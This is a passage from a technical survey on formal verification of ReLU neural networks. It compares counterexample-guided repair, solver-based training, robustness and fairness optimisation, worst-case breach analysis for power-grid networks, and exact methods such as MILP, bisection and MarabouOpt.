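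The optimal mode usually needed fewer rounds of repair, but on the aircraft and digit networks its rounds took so much longer that the early-exit mode was usually faster overall. Within the three-hour limit, the early-exit mode repaired all of these networks, while the optimal mode repaired 82.5% of the aircraft cases and 96% of the digit cases. On the smaller networks, the total times rarely differed by more than 30 seconds. The choice of counterexample made almost no difference to the accuracy of the repaired networks.

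None of the failed repairs showed signs of an endless loop. The sequence 1/6, 1/4, 3/10 comes from a verifier that returns the least helpful counterexamples, which real verifiers apparently do not do. *Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics* (2024) likewise notes that the repair loop is not guaranteed to stop in general but has worked well in practice.

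A falsifier, which searches for counterexamples but cannot prove that none exist, can be faster still. Boetius and colleagues used a gradient search with ten random starting points, and switched to the early-exit verifier once the search found nothing more. On the digit classifier, this combination was the fastest method in 70% of cases, and the optimal verifier was never the fastest. The gradient search took about a tenth as long as the early-exit verifier and could still find larger violations, but it found almost no counterexamples for the aircraft networks.

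Alif and Afrin also use a search that takes little compute in CEGIS-FL, their version of COMET's loop for data holders who do not pool their data. A central server draws random inputs, keeps those with the steepest slopes of the wrong sign, and improves them by local search. The data holders then add a penalty to their training loss for slopes of the wrong sign at these inputs, at other random inputs and at their own examples. This penalty does not need labels for the counterexamples, whereas COMET's method does.

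With CEGIS-FL, the rules failed on less than 0.2% of the domain, at 95% confidence for each network. Without any penalty, the share on COMPAS was 87%. Accuracy hardly changed. Without the counterexamples, the same penalty had to be 10 to 100 times heavier to reach similarly low levels, and on two of the six tasks it did not reach them at any weight tested.

However, a further search found counterexamples for 63% of the rules on the CEGIS-FL networks, compared with 78% for networks trained without a penalty. Alif and Afrin could not certify a single rule for any network of ordinary design. In preliminary runs, their exact mixed-integer check did not finish within 90 seconds per rule. Using counterexamples that take little compute to find made violations rare, but proving that none remain still requires a complete search.

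Returning many counterexamples at once may also be more useful than returning the worst one. In *Hyperlyve*, Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026) train ReLU networks to prove that a control system settles at its resting point. The network's output must be zero at that point, positive everywhere else, and never rise as the system moves. Their verifier splits the domain into the network's linear pieces, checks them in parallel and returns a counterexample for every piece that fails. In an example with eight neurons, 10 of the 16 pieces failed. A query for the single worst violation would have left the other nine for later rounds.

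*Exploiting Partial-Assignment Enumeration in Optimization Modulo Theories* (2025) describes an interrupted OMT search as returning the best values found so far. Such a search would fall between an optimal verifier and an early-exit verifier. Boetius and colleagues leave the study of verifiers other than these two kinds to future work.

Finding the worst counterexample therefore matters much less for training than for the envelope, which requires the exact maximum. Training uses a counterexample only to decide how to change the weights, and a later round can find any counterexample that an earlier round missed.

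### SMiLE: a network designed for the solver

*SMiLE* (Francobaldi, Lombardi and Lodi, 2025) makes the complete search easier by changing the network. Its method enforces rules that compare two inputs anywhere in the domain, including monotonicity, robustness and fairness.

The large main part of a SMiLE network, called the backbone, turns an input into a short list of numbers called an embedding. Two much smaller networks calculate a lower and an upper limit for each number. The SMiLE network moves any number outside its limits to the nearest limit, then computes the output as a weighted sum of the resulting numbers.

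The embedding therefore always stays within the limits, whatever the backbone computes, so the solver can ignore the backbone. For monotonicity, the pair query becomes:

```
x ≤ x′
lower(x)  ≤ e  ≤ upper(x)
lower(x′) ≤ e′ ≤ upper(x′)
v = output(e) − output(e′)
maximise v
```

If the maximum is at most 0, the rule holds for the whole network. If it is positive, the violation may be impossible for the whole network, because the backbone might never produce the embeddings e and e′. Training removes the violation anyway, so SMiLE can restrict the network more than the rule requires.

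This restriction is severe for monotonicity because the query allows x and x′ to be equal while e and e′ differ. The maximum is therefore 0 only if, for a given x, every embedding within the limits gives the same output. A network that passes this check computes the same function as its small limiting networks, up to the solver's tolerance, so the backbone adds nothing. Rules that allow the output to change by a fixed amount leave the backbone some freedom.

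Training has three phases. The first fits the data and keeps the lower limits below the upper ones. The second adds a penalty for the current counterexample, and the weight of this penalty increases while the violation remains. The third drops the data and changes the network's weights only to remove the remaining counterexamples.

SMiLE uses a mixed-integer solver to find counterexamples. An earlier version for rules about single inputs always looked for the worst counterexample, but Francobaldi and colleagues found this too slow for rules about pairs of inputs. The solver now starts with a short time limit and accepts any counterexample it has found by then. If it has neither found one nor proved that none exists, the limit doubles, up to a maximum. The rule is guaranteed only if the solver completes at least one search without finding a violation. Otherwise, the solver still provides an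 upper bound on the largest violation.

All the SMiLE networks in the experiments reached zero violation. The monotonicity tests used nine artificial functions of a single input, so they do not show how SMiLE compares with COMET on real data. In the fairness tests, which used three real datasets, Francobaldi and colleagues limited how much the output could change when only a person's race changed. The SMiLE networks were more accurate than those of CertiFair, a method designed for fairness, and generally at least as fair.

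The robustness test was to recognise handwritten zeros. The limiting networks were linear, so the query contained no ReLUs, however deep the backbone. The rule required that changing each pixel by up to δ move the output score by no more than ε. A prediction is therefore guaranteed to withstand such changes if its score is more than ε from the decision threshold, which takes almost no time to check. SMiLE classified and checked 1,000 test images in 0.03 seconds, while CROWN-IBP, a specialised robustness method, took 11.2 seconds. But CROWN-IBP was more accurate. At the largest δ, 99.0% of its predictions were both correct and verified, compared with 90.6% for SMiLE.

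### Solvers that choose the weights

Other methods use the solver to set the weights directly, so the network satisfies the rule throughout training. *SaDe* (2021) uses MaxSMT to do this for linear models. At each step, the solver must satisfy the rule over the whole domain, but it may only partly meet the goal of reducing the loss. It looks for new weights within a limited distance of the current ones, in the direction that gradient descent would take.

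Applying this to every layer of a neural network would make the constraints highly nonlinear. *DeepSaDe* (2023) therefore uses MaxSMT only for the last layer and trains the earlier layers by gradient descent. The input features that appear in the rule also go straight to the last layer, so the solver can relate them to the output. Francobaldi and colleagues note that the method handles only rules about one input at a time, which excludes monotonicity in its usual form.

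*Mathematical Programming Models for Exact and Interpretable Formulation of Neural Networks* (2025) formulates all of training as a mixed-integer program, with monotonicity or fairness as additional linear constraints. An optimal solution is the best network that satisfies these constraints, so training needs no counterexample loop. The program's size makes this difficult, because it has to describe the network's calculation for every training example.

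A solver could also become a layer of the network, but training would then require the derivative of the solver's answer with respect to the weights. *DisjunctiveNet* (2026) explains that the solution of a mixed-integer program usually has no usable derivative. A small change in the weights may leave a whole-number solution unchanged or make it jump to another. *DisjunctiveNet* therefore uses layers that solve a convex version of the problem, through which gradients can pass. COMET avoids the difficulty by treating each counterexample as a fixed input, so it only has to differentiate the network.

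## The largest robustness violation and the smallest harmful change

Monotonicity compares inputs that have an order, such as a lower and a higher salary, while robustness compares inputs that are close together, such as a photograph and a slightly noisy copy of it. Robustness leads to two optimisation problems. The first fixes how far the input may move and maximises the damage to the output, and the second looks for the smallest move that causes a given amount of damage.

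### Fixing the change or fixing the damage

For a network f and a given input x, the two problems are:

```
largest damage D(r):    maximise |f(x′) − f(x)|
                        subject to distance(x, x′) ≤ r

smallest change R(t):   minimise distance(x, x′)
                        subject to |f(x′) − f(x)| ≥ t
```

At x = 2.5, the example network's output is 1.5. If the input may move by at most 0.5, x′ lies between 2 and 3, where the output ranges from 0 to 3. The largest damage D(0.5) is therefore 1.5. If the specification permits an output change of up to 1, the violation size is 0.5.

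For the second problem, let the damage be 1. Between 2 and 3 the output rises by 3 for each unit of input, so the smallest change R(1) is 1/3.

A verifier checks robustness for one radius r and one tolerance t. The value D(0.5) = 1.5 determines the result for every tolerance at radius 0.5. The output never moves by more than t if t is at least 1.5, but it can if t is smaller. The value R(1) = 1/3 determines, for every radius, whether a change within that radius can move the output by at least 1. Changes smaller than 1/3 always move the output by less than 1, and a change of 1/3 can move it by 1. The two functions contain the same information, since D(r) ≥ t and R(t) ≤ r both mean that some input within r of x moves the output by at least t.

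The second problem requires damage of at least 1. If it required more than 1, the change could get arbitrarily close to 1/3 without reaching it, so no smallest change would exist. The problem can also have no solution. The example network's output stays between 0 and 3 on the whole domain, so no input moves it by at least 2 from its value at input 2.5, and R(2) is +∞ by convention.

The first problem is often easier to solve because the radius narrows the neurons' ranges from the start. For inputs between 2 and 3, every neuron in the example network is stable, so two linear programs are enough to find the highest and lowest outputs. The second problem starts without a radius, but a gradient attack can supply one, because the smallest harmful change cannot be larger than a harmful change already found.

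### Scores and wrong labels

For a classifier, the violation size at x′ is the highest wrong-class score minus the right-class score. If the maximum violation size over all permitted x′ is positive, some permitted change flips the prediction, and if it is negative, none does.

Suppose the right class scores 5 at the original input, and two wrong classes score 4 and 1. Within the permitted radius, the class that scored 4 might always stay at least 0.5 behind the right class, while the class that scored 1 overtakes the right class by at most 0.2. The violation size is then 0.2, and a solver that checked only the original runner-up would miss it.

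One way to cover all the classes is to run a separate query for each wrong class and take the largest answer. The other is a single query with a case distinction. If class 1 is the right one and s1, s2 and s3 are the scores, the query contains:

```
v = s2 − s1  or  v = s3 − s1
maximise v
```

A single query over all classes and separate queries for each class give the same maximum. In the single query, a violation found for one class sets a value that the other classes must exceed. Separate queries can run in parallel, and they also give the worst case for each class, which is useful if some mistakes do more harm than others. *Maximal Robust Neural Network Specifications via Oracle-guided Numerical Optimization* (Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen, 2023) uses separate queries but first runs a fast relaxation to discard classes that cannot give the maximum. In one ten-class example, this left one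 query instead of nine.

Many classifiers end with softmax, a function that turns scores into probabilities. Softmax is not made of linear pieces, but the probabilities are in the same order as the scores, so the solver can leave softmax out and work with the scores.

### Every pair of nearby inputs

Both problems so far concern local robustness, which covers the inputs around one given input, whereas global robustness covers every pair of nearby inputs in the domain. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines a network output as globally robust if it differs by at most δ between any two inputs that differ by at most ε in every feature. The paper's example is adaptive cruise control, where similar traffic situations should lead to similar control actions.

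The corresponding optimisation problem is a pair query in which the distance limit replaces the order x ≤ x′. For the example network and a distance of 1, the maximum is 3, at the inputs 2 and 3. The local maximum around the input 2.5 is only 1.5 for the same distance, so checking only that input would have made the network seem more robust than it is.

As with monotonicity, the second copy of the network and the neurons' wider ranges make the pair query harder to solve. The local query around 2.5 with a radius of 0.5 involves a single phase pattern, whereas the global one starts with 256.

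Some methods reduce this by tracking how much each neuron can differ between the two copies. If a neuron's totals differ by d, its outputs differ by an amount between 0 and d. A linear relaxation loses part of this information when the sign of d is unknown. For example, if d is known only to lie between −0.5 and 0.5, the relaxation that Fukuda and colleagues start from lets the outputs differ by up to 0.25 even when the totals are equal. Their tool, SABRE, therefore splits the problem into two cases, one where d is positive and one where it is negative. On a set of 817 problems, SABRE was faster and solved more of them than methods that split on the phases of individual neurons. However, Fukuda and colleagues describe their method as incomplete. The phases can remain undecided after every split, so SABRE may give only an upper bound on the maximum.

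*Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) also works with differences between two copies. Its tool handled a network with more than 500 input features and often needed no splitting.

A classifier that predicts at least two classes cannot be robust at every input, because a tiny change flips the label of inputs right at the boundary between classes. In *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*, Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024) therefore define global robustness only over inputs above a certain confidence, which is the predicted class's score minus the next highest score. They look for the lowest confidence threshold above which a given kind of change never flips the label. Finding it is again a maximisation problem, because the threshold is the highest confidence of any input that the change can flip.

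Their tool, VHAGaR, formulates the search as a mixed-integer program and uses a gradient attack to find good starting values. One test checked whether a black square of 3 by 3 pixels in the centre of an image could make a network classify a handwritten 2 as a 3. Within three hours, VHAGaR found the exact confidence threshold for a small convolutional network. Sampling images gave a threshold about a third as high, which would have suggested that the network was safe at confidence levels where it was not. Across all the tests, the average gap between VHAGaR's lower and upper bounds was 1.9, compared with 154.7 for Marabou, a general verifier based on Reluplex.

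A confidence threshold can also make the guarantee empty. If no input in the domain reaches the required confidence, the rule holds only because it applies to nothing, as *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* points out. A user can check for this with one more query that maximises the confidence over the domain.

### Exact smallest changes

An adversarial example is a slightly altered input that a network misclassifies. Gradient attacks find adversarial examples quickly, but an attack may fail only because it is weak. In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) measured how good an attack and a defence were by using the exact size of the smallest change that causes a misclassification.

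They trained a network with fewer than 100 hidden neurons to recognise handwritten digits with 97% accuracy. For each of ten images and each of the nine wrong digits, they first ran a gradient attack. The smallest change that would produce the wrong digit lay between 0 and the size of the change the attack found. They narrowed this interval by bisection, using Reluplex at each step to check whether a smaller change could produce the same wrong digit, until the interval was narrower than 0.001. On a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, the average smallest change per pixel was about 0.04, so the result was precise to within a few per cent.

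The attack came within about 12% of the minimum on average, but in many cases the true minimum was 30% or 40% smaller than the change the attack found. In those cases, gradient descent had started in the wrong direction and ended at a worse local solution. When Carlini and colleagues moved the starting point slightly towards the true minimum, the attack found that minimum, but moving it randomly did not help much.

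The defence was adversarial training, which trains a network on examples produced by an attack. In the 35 cases that Reluplex solved for both networks, the average smallest change rose from 0.039 to 0.165. No future attack can overturn this result for those images and networks, whereas new attacks had broken many earlier defences. But in 7 of the 35 cases, adversarial training reduced the smallest change, by an average of 12.8%.

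These averages come from the cases that were easiest to solve. Reluplex finished only 38 of the 90 cases for the ordinary network, compared with 81 for the adversarially trained one. When the distance was the sum of all pixel changes, it finished 6 and 64 cases respectively. That distance requires an absolute value for each of the 784 pixels, and each one adds a ReLU to the query. When a case times out, the smallest change found is only an upper bound on the minimum.

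### Regions with more room in some directions

The smallest harmful change measures robustness with one number, which depends on the nearest decision boundary, but a network may tolerate much larger changes in some features. MaRVeL, the system of Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen, therefore gives each feature its own interval. A robust region defined by these intervals is maximal if extending any of them would include an adversarial example. An input can have many maximal regions, because extending one interval may limit another, so MaRVeL searches for a large one.

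MaRVeL starts with a region that contains only the given input and enlarges it in small steps. At each step, a mixed-integer solver finds the inputs in the region where a wrong class comes closest to the right one. MaRVeL uses these worst points to determine which directions the region can still grow in, so it needs the location of the maximum as well as its size. If the region contains an adversarial example, MaRVeL returns to the previous region and stops extending the intervals responsible.

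In an example with two features, the input was (0.075, 0.93). After 90 steps, MaRVeL returned a region from 0.065 to 0.878 in the first feature and from 0.649 to 1 in the second. Within this region, the input's first feature could increase by 0.803 but decrease by only 0.01.

On a digit classifier with 100 neurons, the intervals had an average width of 0.196, while the largest region with equal intervals had a width of 0.073. MaRVeL took 42 minutes per image. An earlier method based on relaxations took about half a minute, but its intervals had an average width of only 0.027.

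MaRVeL's regions are proven robust, but they are not always maximal. To save time, MaRVeL encodes only some neurons exactly in larger networks, limits each solver call to 100 seconds, and stops extending some intervals when it doesn't have to.

### Breaches of physical limits in a power grid

In power engineering, the size of a violation has a direct physical meaning. A neural network's prediction of the cheapest safe operating point for a grid may exceed the limit of a generator or transmission line, and exceeding it by 1 megawatt is much less serious than exceeding it by 1,000.

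Venzke, Qu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Optimal Power Flow*, computed the largest breach with mixed-integer programming. Their networks had three hidden layers of 50 neurons and predicted generator output from the demand at each point of the grid. They used a linear approximation of the power equations, so the whole problem stayed linear apart from the neurons' phases. Each demand could vary independently between 60% and 100% of its maximum. The table compares the worst breach among 100,000 sampled situations with the worst in the whole domain, in megawatts and averaged over five networks per grid:

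| Nodes in the grid | Generators: samples | Generators: domain | Lines: samples | Lines: domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| 57 | 4.2 | 23.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 118 | 149.4 | 997.8 | 15.6 | 510.8 |
| 300 | 474.5 | 3,658.5 | 692.7 | 3,449.3 |

Across all seven grids, the worst-case violation averaged 6.7 times the largest violation found by sampling. For the lines of the 118-node grid, it was 32.7 times as large. Computing the maxima took about five minutes per network on a laptop, mostly to tighten the neurons' ranges. *Self-Certifying Primal-Dual Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Batch Economic Dispatch* (2025) reports that later studies found the same pattern, with worst cases often orders of magnitude larger than the average.

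The breaches that Venzke and colleagues found are real, but their method doesn't strictly guarantee that the largest one is the true maximum. To speed up the search, they fixed the phase of the 56.5% of neurons that were always active or always inactive in the samples. A fixed neuron might change phase at an input that wasn't sampled, so the true maximum could be higher.

They also calculated how far a prediction can be from the true optimum. This requires adding the optimality conditions of the original problem as constraints. The calculation took 25.6 minutes for the 118-node grid and did not finish within three hours for the two largest grids.

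A year later, *Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Minimising Worst-Case Violations in DC Optimal Power Flow* (2021) added breaches of generator limits to the training loss, which cut the worst-case violation by at least 25%.

The exact power equations multiply voltages together, so they cannot be written in linear arithmetic. In *Global Performance Guarantees for Neural Network Models of AC Power Flow*, Chevalier and Chatzivasileiadis (2022) report that an earlier attempt to find the worst line breach on a 39-node grid did not finish within five hours. They therefore computed upper bounds on the largest prediction error for grids of 14 to 200 nodes. They could not use the leading neural network verifiers directly, partly because these return only "safe" or "unsafe", not a maximum.

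By 2025, Giraud and colleagues had put such a verifier inside a bisection loop, for grids of up to 793 nodes and networks with three hidden layers of up to 250 neurons. In the largest grid, training against worst-case violations lowered the upper bound on the voltage breach from 53.0 to 0.35 times the nominal voltage, but the largest breach among the test samples rose from 0.01 to 0.05. It is hard to tell how much the network improved, because the original network's true maximum lies between 0.01 and 53.0, and Giraud and colleagues attribute some of their very large bounds to loose relaxations. Training may therefore have made the network easier to verify as well as safer.

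The verification community now treats this as a standard problem. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes a benchmark for checking whether worst-case breaches of the power equations and the grid's limits stay within a tolerance. Each benchmark network has a second part that calculates the breaches, because the competition's query language has no trigonometric functions.

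### What the maximum depends on

A maximum violation is easy to interpret in megawatts but not in classifier scores. Multiplying all the weights and biases of the last layer by ten makes every score and every violation ten times as large without changing the predictions, so violation sizes in scores are hard to compare between networks. The smallest change that flips a label avoids this problem because it is measured in the units of the input.

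Those units also need care. If a lending model takes salary in dollars and age in years, a limit of 1 on the change in each feature allows salary to change by one dollar and age by one year. Rescaling both features to a range from 0 to 1 makes the numbers comparable, but it treats a tenth of the salary range as equivalent to a tenth of the age range. Whoever sets up the query has to decide whether this equivalence is reasonable.

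The choice of distance matters just as much. Changing each of 784 pixels by 0.04 is small if distance is the largest change to any pixel, but large if distance is the sum of the changes, which is about 31. Turning a single black pixel white gives a sum of only 1, but it is the largest possible change under the first distance. A brighter or slightly shifted image is not close to the original under either distance, even if a person would hardly notice the difference. VHAGaR therefore has separate encodings for changes such as brightness, shifts and rotation.

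The domain determines which inputs the solver may use. In Giraud and colleagues' training data, demands at different points of the grid tended to rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.75, but the verifier searched every combination within the limits, including ones with the lowest demand at one point and the highest at a neighbouring point. VHAGaR's search also includes images that are pure noise. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen note that the search could in theory be restricted to meaningful images, but that this would require a formal description of them, which generally does not exist.

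If the search domain includes unrealistic inputs, an acceptable maximum violation still guarantees that the violation is acceptable for every realistic input. A maximum that is too large is inconclusive for realistic inputs, because it may occur at an input that never arises in practice.

### Excluding unrealistic worst cases

The most direct remedy is to add constraints on the input. A grid operator could require that neighbouring demands differ by at most 20 percentage points, or that total demand stay below a known peak. A lender could require that an applicant's years of employment not exceed their age minus 16. These rules are linear, so an OMT solver accepts them without any change to the method, and they cannot raise the maximum. It is hard, however, to choose rules that always hold. A correlation describes what usually happens, and a storm or a power cut may produce a combination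 that the rule excludes and the guarantee therefore does not cover.

Venzke and colleagues instead narrowed the range of every demand. The worst cases in their study were at the boundary of the domain, where a network has training data on only one side. When they verified the same networks for three of the grids with demands between 68% and 92%, all the worst-case figures fell to less than a fifth of their original values. They conclude that a network should be trained on a wider domain than the one in which it will operate.

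This has limits. On the 118-node grid, which has 99 demands, narrowing each range to 60% of its width leaves 0.6⁹⁹ of the domain's volume, less than one part in 10²¹. Widening the training domain instead also has limits, because the original problem often has no solution when demands exceed 100%. Giraud and colleagues also found that, for networks that predict voltages, the upper bounds stayed large even on very small domains because the relaxation of the nonlinear equations was still loose.

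Adding a secondary objective can make the worst case more realistic without changing the domain. In lexicographic mode, an OMT solver can pick, among the inputs that attain the maximum, the one closest to a typical input. This helps only if several inputs attain the maximum, because otherwise the solver has to return the only one that does, however strange it is.

The user can relax the first objective to give the solver more choice. For example, the query could require a violation of at least 90% of the maximum and minimise the distance to the nearest recorded input. If the closest such input is far from all the records, the severe violations probably do not matter in practice. But the query needs a case distinction, or a separate run, for every record, and an input's distance from past data does not establish whether it can occur.

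Sometimes the operator can prevent the damage without knowing whether the worst case is realistic. Giraud and colleagues point out that the operator controls generator settings, so software can cut any excessive setting back to its limit. Software cannot cut back voltages and line flows this way because they follow from the physics of the grid, so the bound on the worst case matters more for them.

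## Other exact ways to find the maximum

A user can find the largest violation, and prove that nothing exceeds it, without an OMT solver. They can call a yes-or-no verifier repeatedly, give the network to a mixed-integer solver, or modify a verifier so that it optimises during its search. Mixed-integer solvers have handled much larger networks than those on which Sivaraman and colleagues used OMT.

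### Bisection with a yes-or-no verifier

Bisection needs only a complete verifier, meaning one that always reaches the correct answer if it has enough time. The example network's output stays between 0 and 3, so its largest fall must also lie between 0 and 3. The first call asks whether the output ever falls by more than the midpoint, 1.5. It does, so the maximum lies between 1.5 and 3, and the second call tests the midpoint of that range:

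| Call | Does the output ever fall by more than... | Answer | The maximum lies between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | yes | 1.5 and 3 |
| 2 | 2.25 | no | 1.5 and 2.25 |
| 3 | 1.875 | yes | 1.875 and 2.25 |
| 4 | 2.0625 | no | 1.875 and 2.0625 |
| ... | | | |
| 15 | 1.99997 | yes | 1.99997 and 2.00006 |

Each call halves the range, so it takes 15 calls to make it narrower than 0.0001. The OMT solver needed three calls for the exact answer, because after each successful call it ran a linear program to find the largest violation with the same phases. After a successful call, bisection uses only the fact that some pair exceeds the threshold.

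Like pure binary search inside an OMT solver, bisection never reaches exactly 2. Every threshold it tries is a multiple of 3 divided by a power of two, which can never equal 2. Strong and colleagues point out that bisection always stops if the ends of the range are floating-point numbers, but may run forever if they are real numbers. In practice, the user chooses a tolerance.

The calls become harder as the range narrows. If the maximum is 2, a verifier can rule out a threshold of 2.25 while overestimating the maximum by up to 0.25, but to rule out 2.0625 it can overestimate by at most 0.0625. Because the calls also overlap, a verifier that saves nothing between them repeats much of its work.

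Running several verifiers in parallel reduces the number of rounds. For example, three verifiers can test three thresholds at once and cut the range to a quarter, so eight rounds are enough instead of 15. A verifier that returns counterexamples helps more. The user can work out the phases of the returned pair, use a linear program to find the largest violation with those phases, and then ask the verifier whether any violation exceeds it. This is the offline OMT procedure with a network verifier in place of the SMT solver, and it ends with the exact answer.

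### Mixed-integer linear programming

A mixed-integer linear program (MILP) represents the phase of each unstable neuron by a variable a, which is 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if it is inactive. For a neuron with total y and output z, where y lies between l and u, Tjeng and colleagues use these constraints:

```
z ≥ 0
z ≥ y
z ≤ y − l·(1 − a)
z ≤ u·a
a = 0  or  a = 1
```

If a is 1, the third line becomes z ≤ y, which together with the second gives z = y. If a is 0, the fourth line becomes z ≤ 0, so z is 0 and y cannot be positive. The pair query for the example network has eight variables like a, four for each copy. The condition x ≤ x′ and the objective v do not change.

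The solver first lets every a take any value between 0 and 1. This relaxation is a linear program, and its maximum is an upper bound on the true maximum. The solver then chooses a variable with a fractional value, sets it to 0 in one branch and to 1 in the other, and solves both linear programs. It discards any branch whose upper bound does not exceed the best violation found so far.

The constants l and u determine how loose the relaxation is. The total of neuron 4 in the example is x − 3, so l is −3 and u is 2 on the full domain. At x = 3 its true output is 0, but with a = 0.6 the relaxation allows any output up to 1.2. In general, the error is largest at y = 0, where it equals −l·u/(u − l). This maximum would be 5 if the user knew only that y lies between −10 and 10, and 0.25 if x were limited to between 2.5 and 3.5. Several earlier encodings used the larger of −l and u in place of both,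 which raises the maximum error for neuron 4 from 1.2 to 1.5.

The constants must also be valid. Setting u to 1 for neuron 4 would exclude every input above 4, and the worst violation could be among them.

These errors add up across neurons. For the example network's pair query, the first relaxation has a maximum of 11.8, although the true maximum is 2. It reaches 11.8 at x = x′ = 3, where the true violation is 0, because the relaxation lets the two copies of the network give different outputs for the same input.

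Bound tightening tries to narrow l and u before the search starts. Interval arithmetic could not settle the phase of the second-layer neuron ReLU(f(x) + 1), where f is the example network. Three methods give these ranges for f(x):

| Method | Range of f(x) |
|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | −18 to 20 |
| Linear programs over the relaxation | −5.2 to 8 |
| Exact mixed-integer programs | 0 to 3 |

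Only the last range proves that the neuron is always active. But better bounds require more computation. *Pruning for efficient deterministic global optimization over trained ReLU neural networks* (2026) notes that the linear-programming method must solve two programs per neuron, which scales badly to deep and large networks. One of the aircraft networks, with 300 ReLUs, would need 600 programs. A pair query does not double this number, because both inputs have the same domain and the bounds for one copy of the network also hold for the other.

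Tjeng and colleagues reduced the average time per image on a digit classifier from 7.8 to 3.5 seconds by using linear programs only for neurons whose phase was still undecided. The solver's search tree averaged 1.9 nodes with good bounds and 650 nodes with the weaker bounds for all valid images.

Tjeng and colleagues could also verify networks with more than 100,000 ReLUs because most of those neurons were stable, meaning they could not change phase within the small permitted input changes. For one digit classifier, they determined that an attacker who could change each pixel by up to 0.1 could get exactly 4.38% of test images misclassified. Their tool, MIPVerify, found the smallest change that causes a misclassification 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex.

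Wide domains and long chains of calculation remain difficult. In *Scaling Mixed-Integer Programming for Certification of Neural Network Controllers Using Bounds Tightening*, Sosnin and Tsay (2024) study networks that control a system over several time steps. The bounds must pass through the network again at every step, so any looseness can accumulate. Sosnin and Tsay describe bound tightening as a partial remedy.

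Changing a mixed-integer verifier into an optimiser takes very little work. The verifier's program requires the rule to fail and maximises the constant 0, because any solution will do. To find the worst case, the user removes that requirement and maximises v.

### Branch and bound inside a verifier

Strong and colleagues modified Marabou, the verifier that succeeded Reluplex, to find maxima directly. Their version, MarabouOpt, searches partial phase patterns, which leave the phases of some neurons undetermined. Such a neuron only has to satisfy z ≥ 0 and z ≥ y, along with fixed limits on y and z.

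All these constraints are linear. For each partial pattern, MarabouOpt solves a linear program whose maximum is an upper bound for every way of completing the pattern. It then does one of three things:

- If the bound is below the best value found so far, it discards the pattern.
- If the solution happens to satisfy every ReLU exactly, the bound is the pattern's true maximum, and MarabouOpt stores it if it is the best so far.
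- Otherwise, it picks an undetermined neuron and splits the pattern in two, with the neuron active in one part and inactive in the other.

The fixed-input query for input 4 of the example network shows how this works. The query looks for the highest output at any input x′ from 0 to 4. Neurons 2, 3 and 4 are undetermined at the start:

```
no further phase fixed   bound 9, at x′ = 1   true output there: 1
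  neuron 3 active        bound 3, at x′ = 3   true output there: 3
  neuron 3 inactive      bound 1, at x′ = 1   discard, since 1 < 3
```

The first linear program sets neuron 3's output to 2 at x′ = 1, where it should be 0, so the search splits on neuron 3. With neuron 3 active, the linear program gives an output of 3, and its solution satisfies all the ReLUs even though the search has not fixed the phases of neurons 2 and 4. With neuron 3 inactive, no output can exceed 1. The search answers the query with three linear programs, although there are eight phase patterns.

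The linear program is exact once every neuron has a fixed phase, so the search always ends. But it can visit exponentially many phase patterns, and MarabouOpt's relaxation is looser than the mixed-integer encoding's. For the pair query on the example network, MarabouOpt's first upper bound is 33, hardly better than the 38 from interval arithmetic. The mixed-integer relaxation gives 11.8.

An ordinary verifier runs almost the same search but stops at the first counterexample. Strong and colleagues argue that most complete verifiers could become optimisers in a similar way, by storing the counterexample and continuing to look for a worse one.

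Some verifiers instead calculate the exact set of possible outputs, one linear piece at a time. They can then find the maximum by solving one linear program per piece. Checking a rule takes one linear program per piece for each inequality in the rule, so optimisation can require less computation than verification. The verifier must record which inputs produce each piece, or it will find the size of the largest violation but not the input that causes it.

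The number of pieces in a ReLU network can grow exponentially, but the parallel method of Yarbrough and colleagues lists them more than 150 times faster than competing tools. It treats the pieces inside each region of a layer as a separate branch, so processors don't have to share a queue. The tool returns proofs and counterexamples rather than maxima, but one of its tests evaluates the network at every corner of every piece. A function that is linear on each piece has its maximum at one of those corners.

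### A test on 785 queries

Strong and colleagues compared three exact methods: MarabouOpt, MIPVerify, and MarabouBin, which runs a bisection loop around the unmodified Marabou. The bisection stopped when the range was narrower than 0.0001. Each query ran on one processor with a two-hour limit.

The queries came from three applications. The 45 aircraft collision-avoidance networks have 300 ReLUs each. The runway networks have 32 to 128 ReLUs and estimate an aircraft's position from a small grey image. The networks for handwritten digits have 100 to 800. The table shows how many queries each method solved:

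| Query | Total | MIPVerify | MarabouOpt | MarabouBin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft: largest lead of a wrong output | 180 | 90 | 97 | 82 |
| Aircraft: smallest harmful change to one input | 225 | 138 | 174 | 123 |
| Runway: largest predicted distance from the centre line | 180 | 180 | 126 | 120 |
| Digits: smallest harmful change | 200 | 61 | 14 | 29 |

Together, the methods solved 522 of the 785 queries. MIPVerify alone solved 86 of these, MarabouOpt alone solved 36, and MarabouBin alone solved 3. Running MIPVerify and MarabouOpt side by side would therefore have solved all but 3 of the 522. No method solved the remaining third of the queries, even though the largest network had only 800 ReLUs.

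On the aircraft networks, MIPVerify solved 90 queries about the largest lead in an average of 13 seconds, while MarabouOpt solved 97 in an average of more than ten minutes. But MarabouOpt solved some of the harder aircraft queries on which MIPVerify ran out of time.

MarabouOpt solved more queries than bisection in three of the four groups, as expected, since it doesn't restart its search. Its poor result on the digits surprised Strong and colleagues, who don't explain it. Bisection may have done better there because it began with half the permitted change. If it found a harmful change in that range, it never had to search the full range, and a narrower range leaves fewer neurons undetermined.

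The exact answers varied widely within a single network. On a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, changing each pixel in one image of a digit by at most 0.001 was enough to cause a mistake. For another image, causing a particular mistake took a change of at least 0.048.

The experiment has two gaps for monotonicity. Every query involves only one copy of a network, so none is as hard as a pair query on the same network. Strong and colleagues also did not include an OMT solver.

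### How close gradient methods come

The exact answers also made it possible to check three gradient methods on the queries about the largest output. The fast gradient sign method takes one step, projected gradient descent takes many, and L-BFGS also estimates how the slope changes. Their median times were 0.13, 0.19 and 0.35 seconds.

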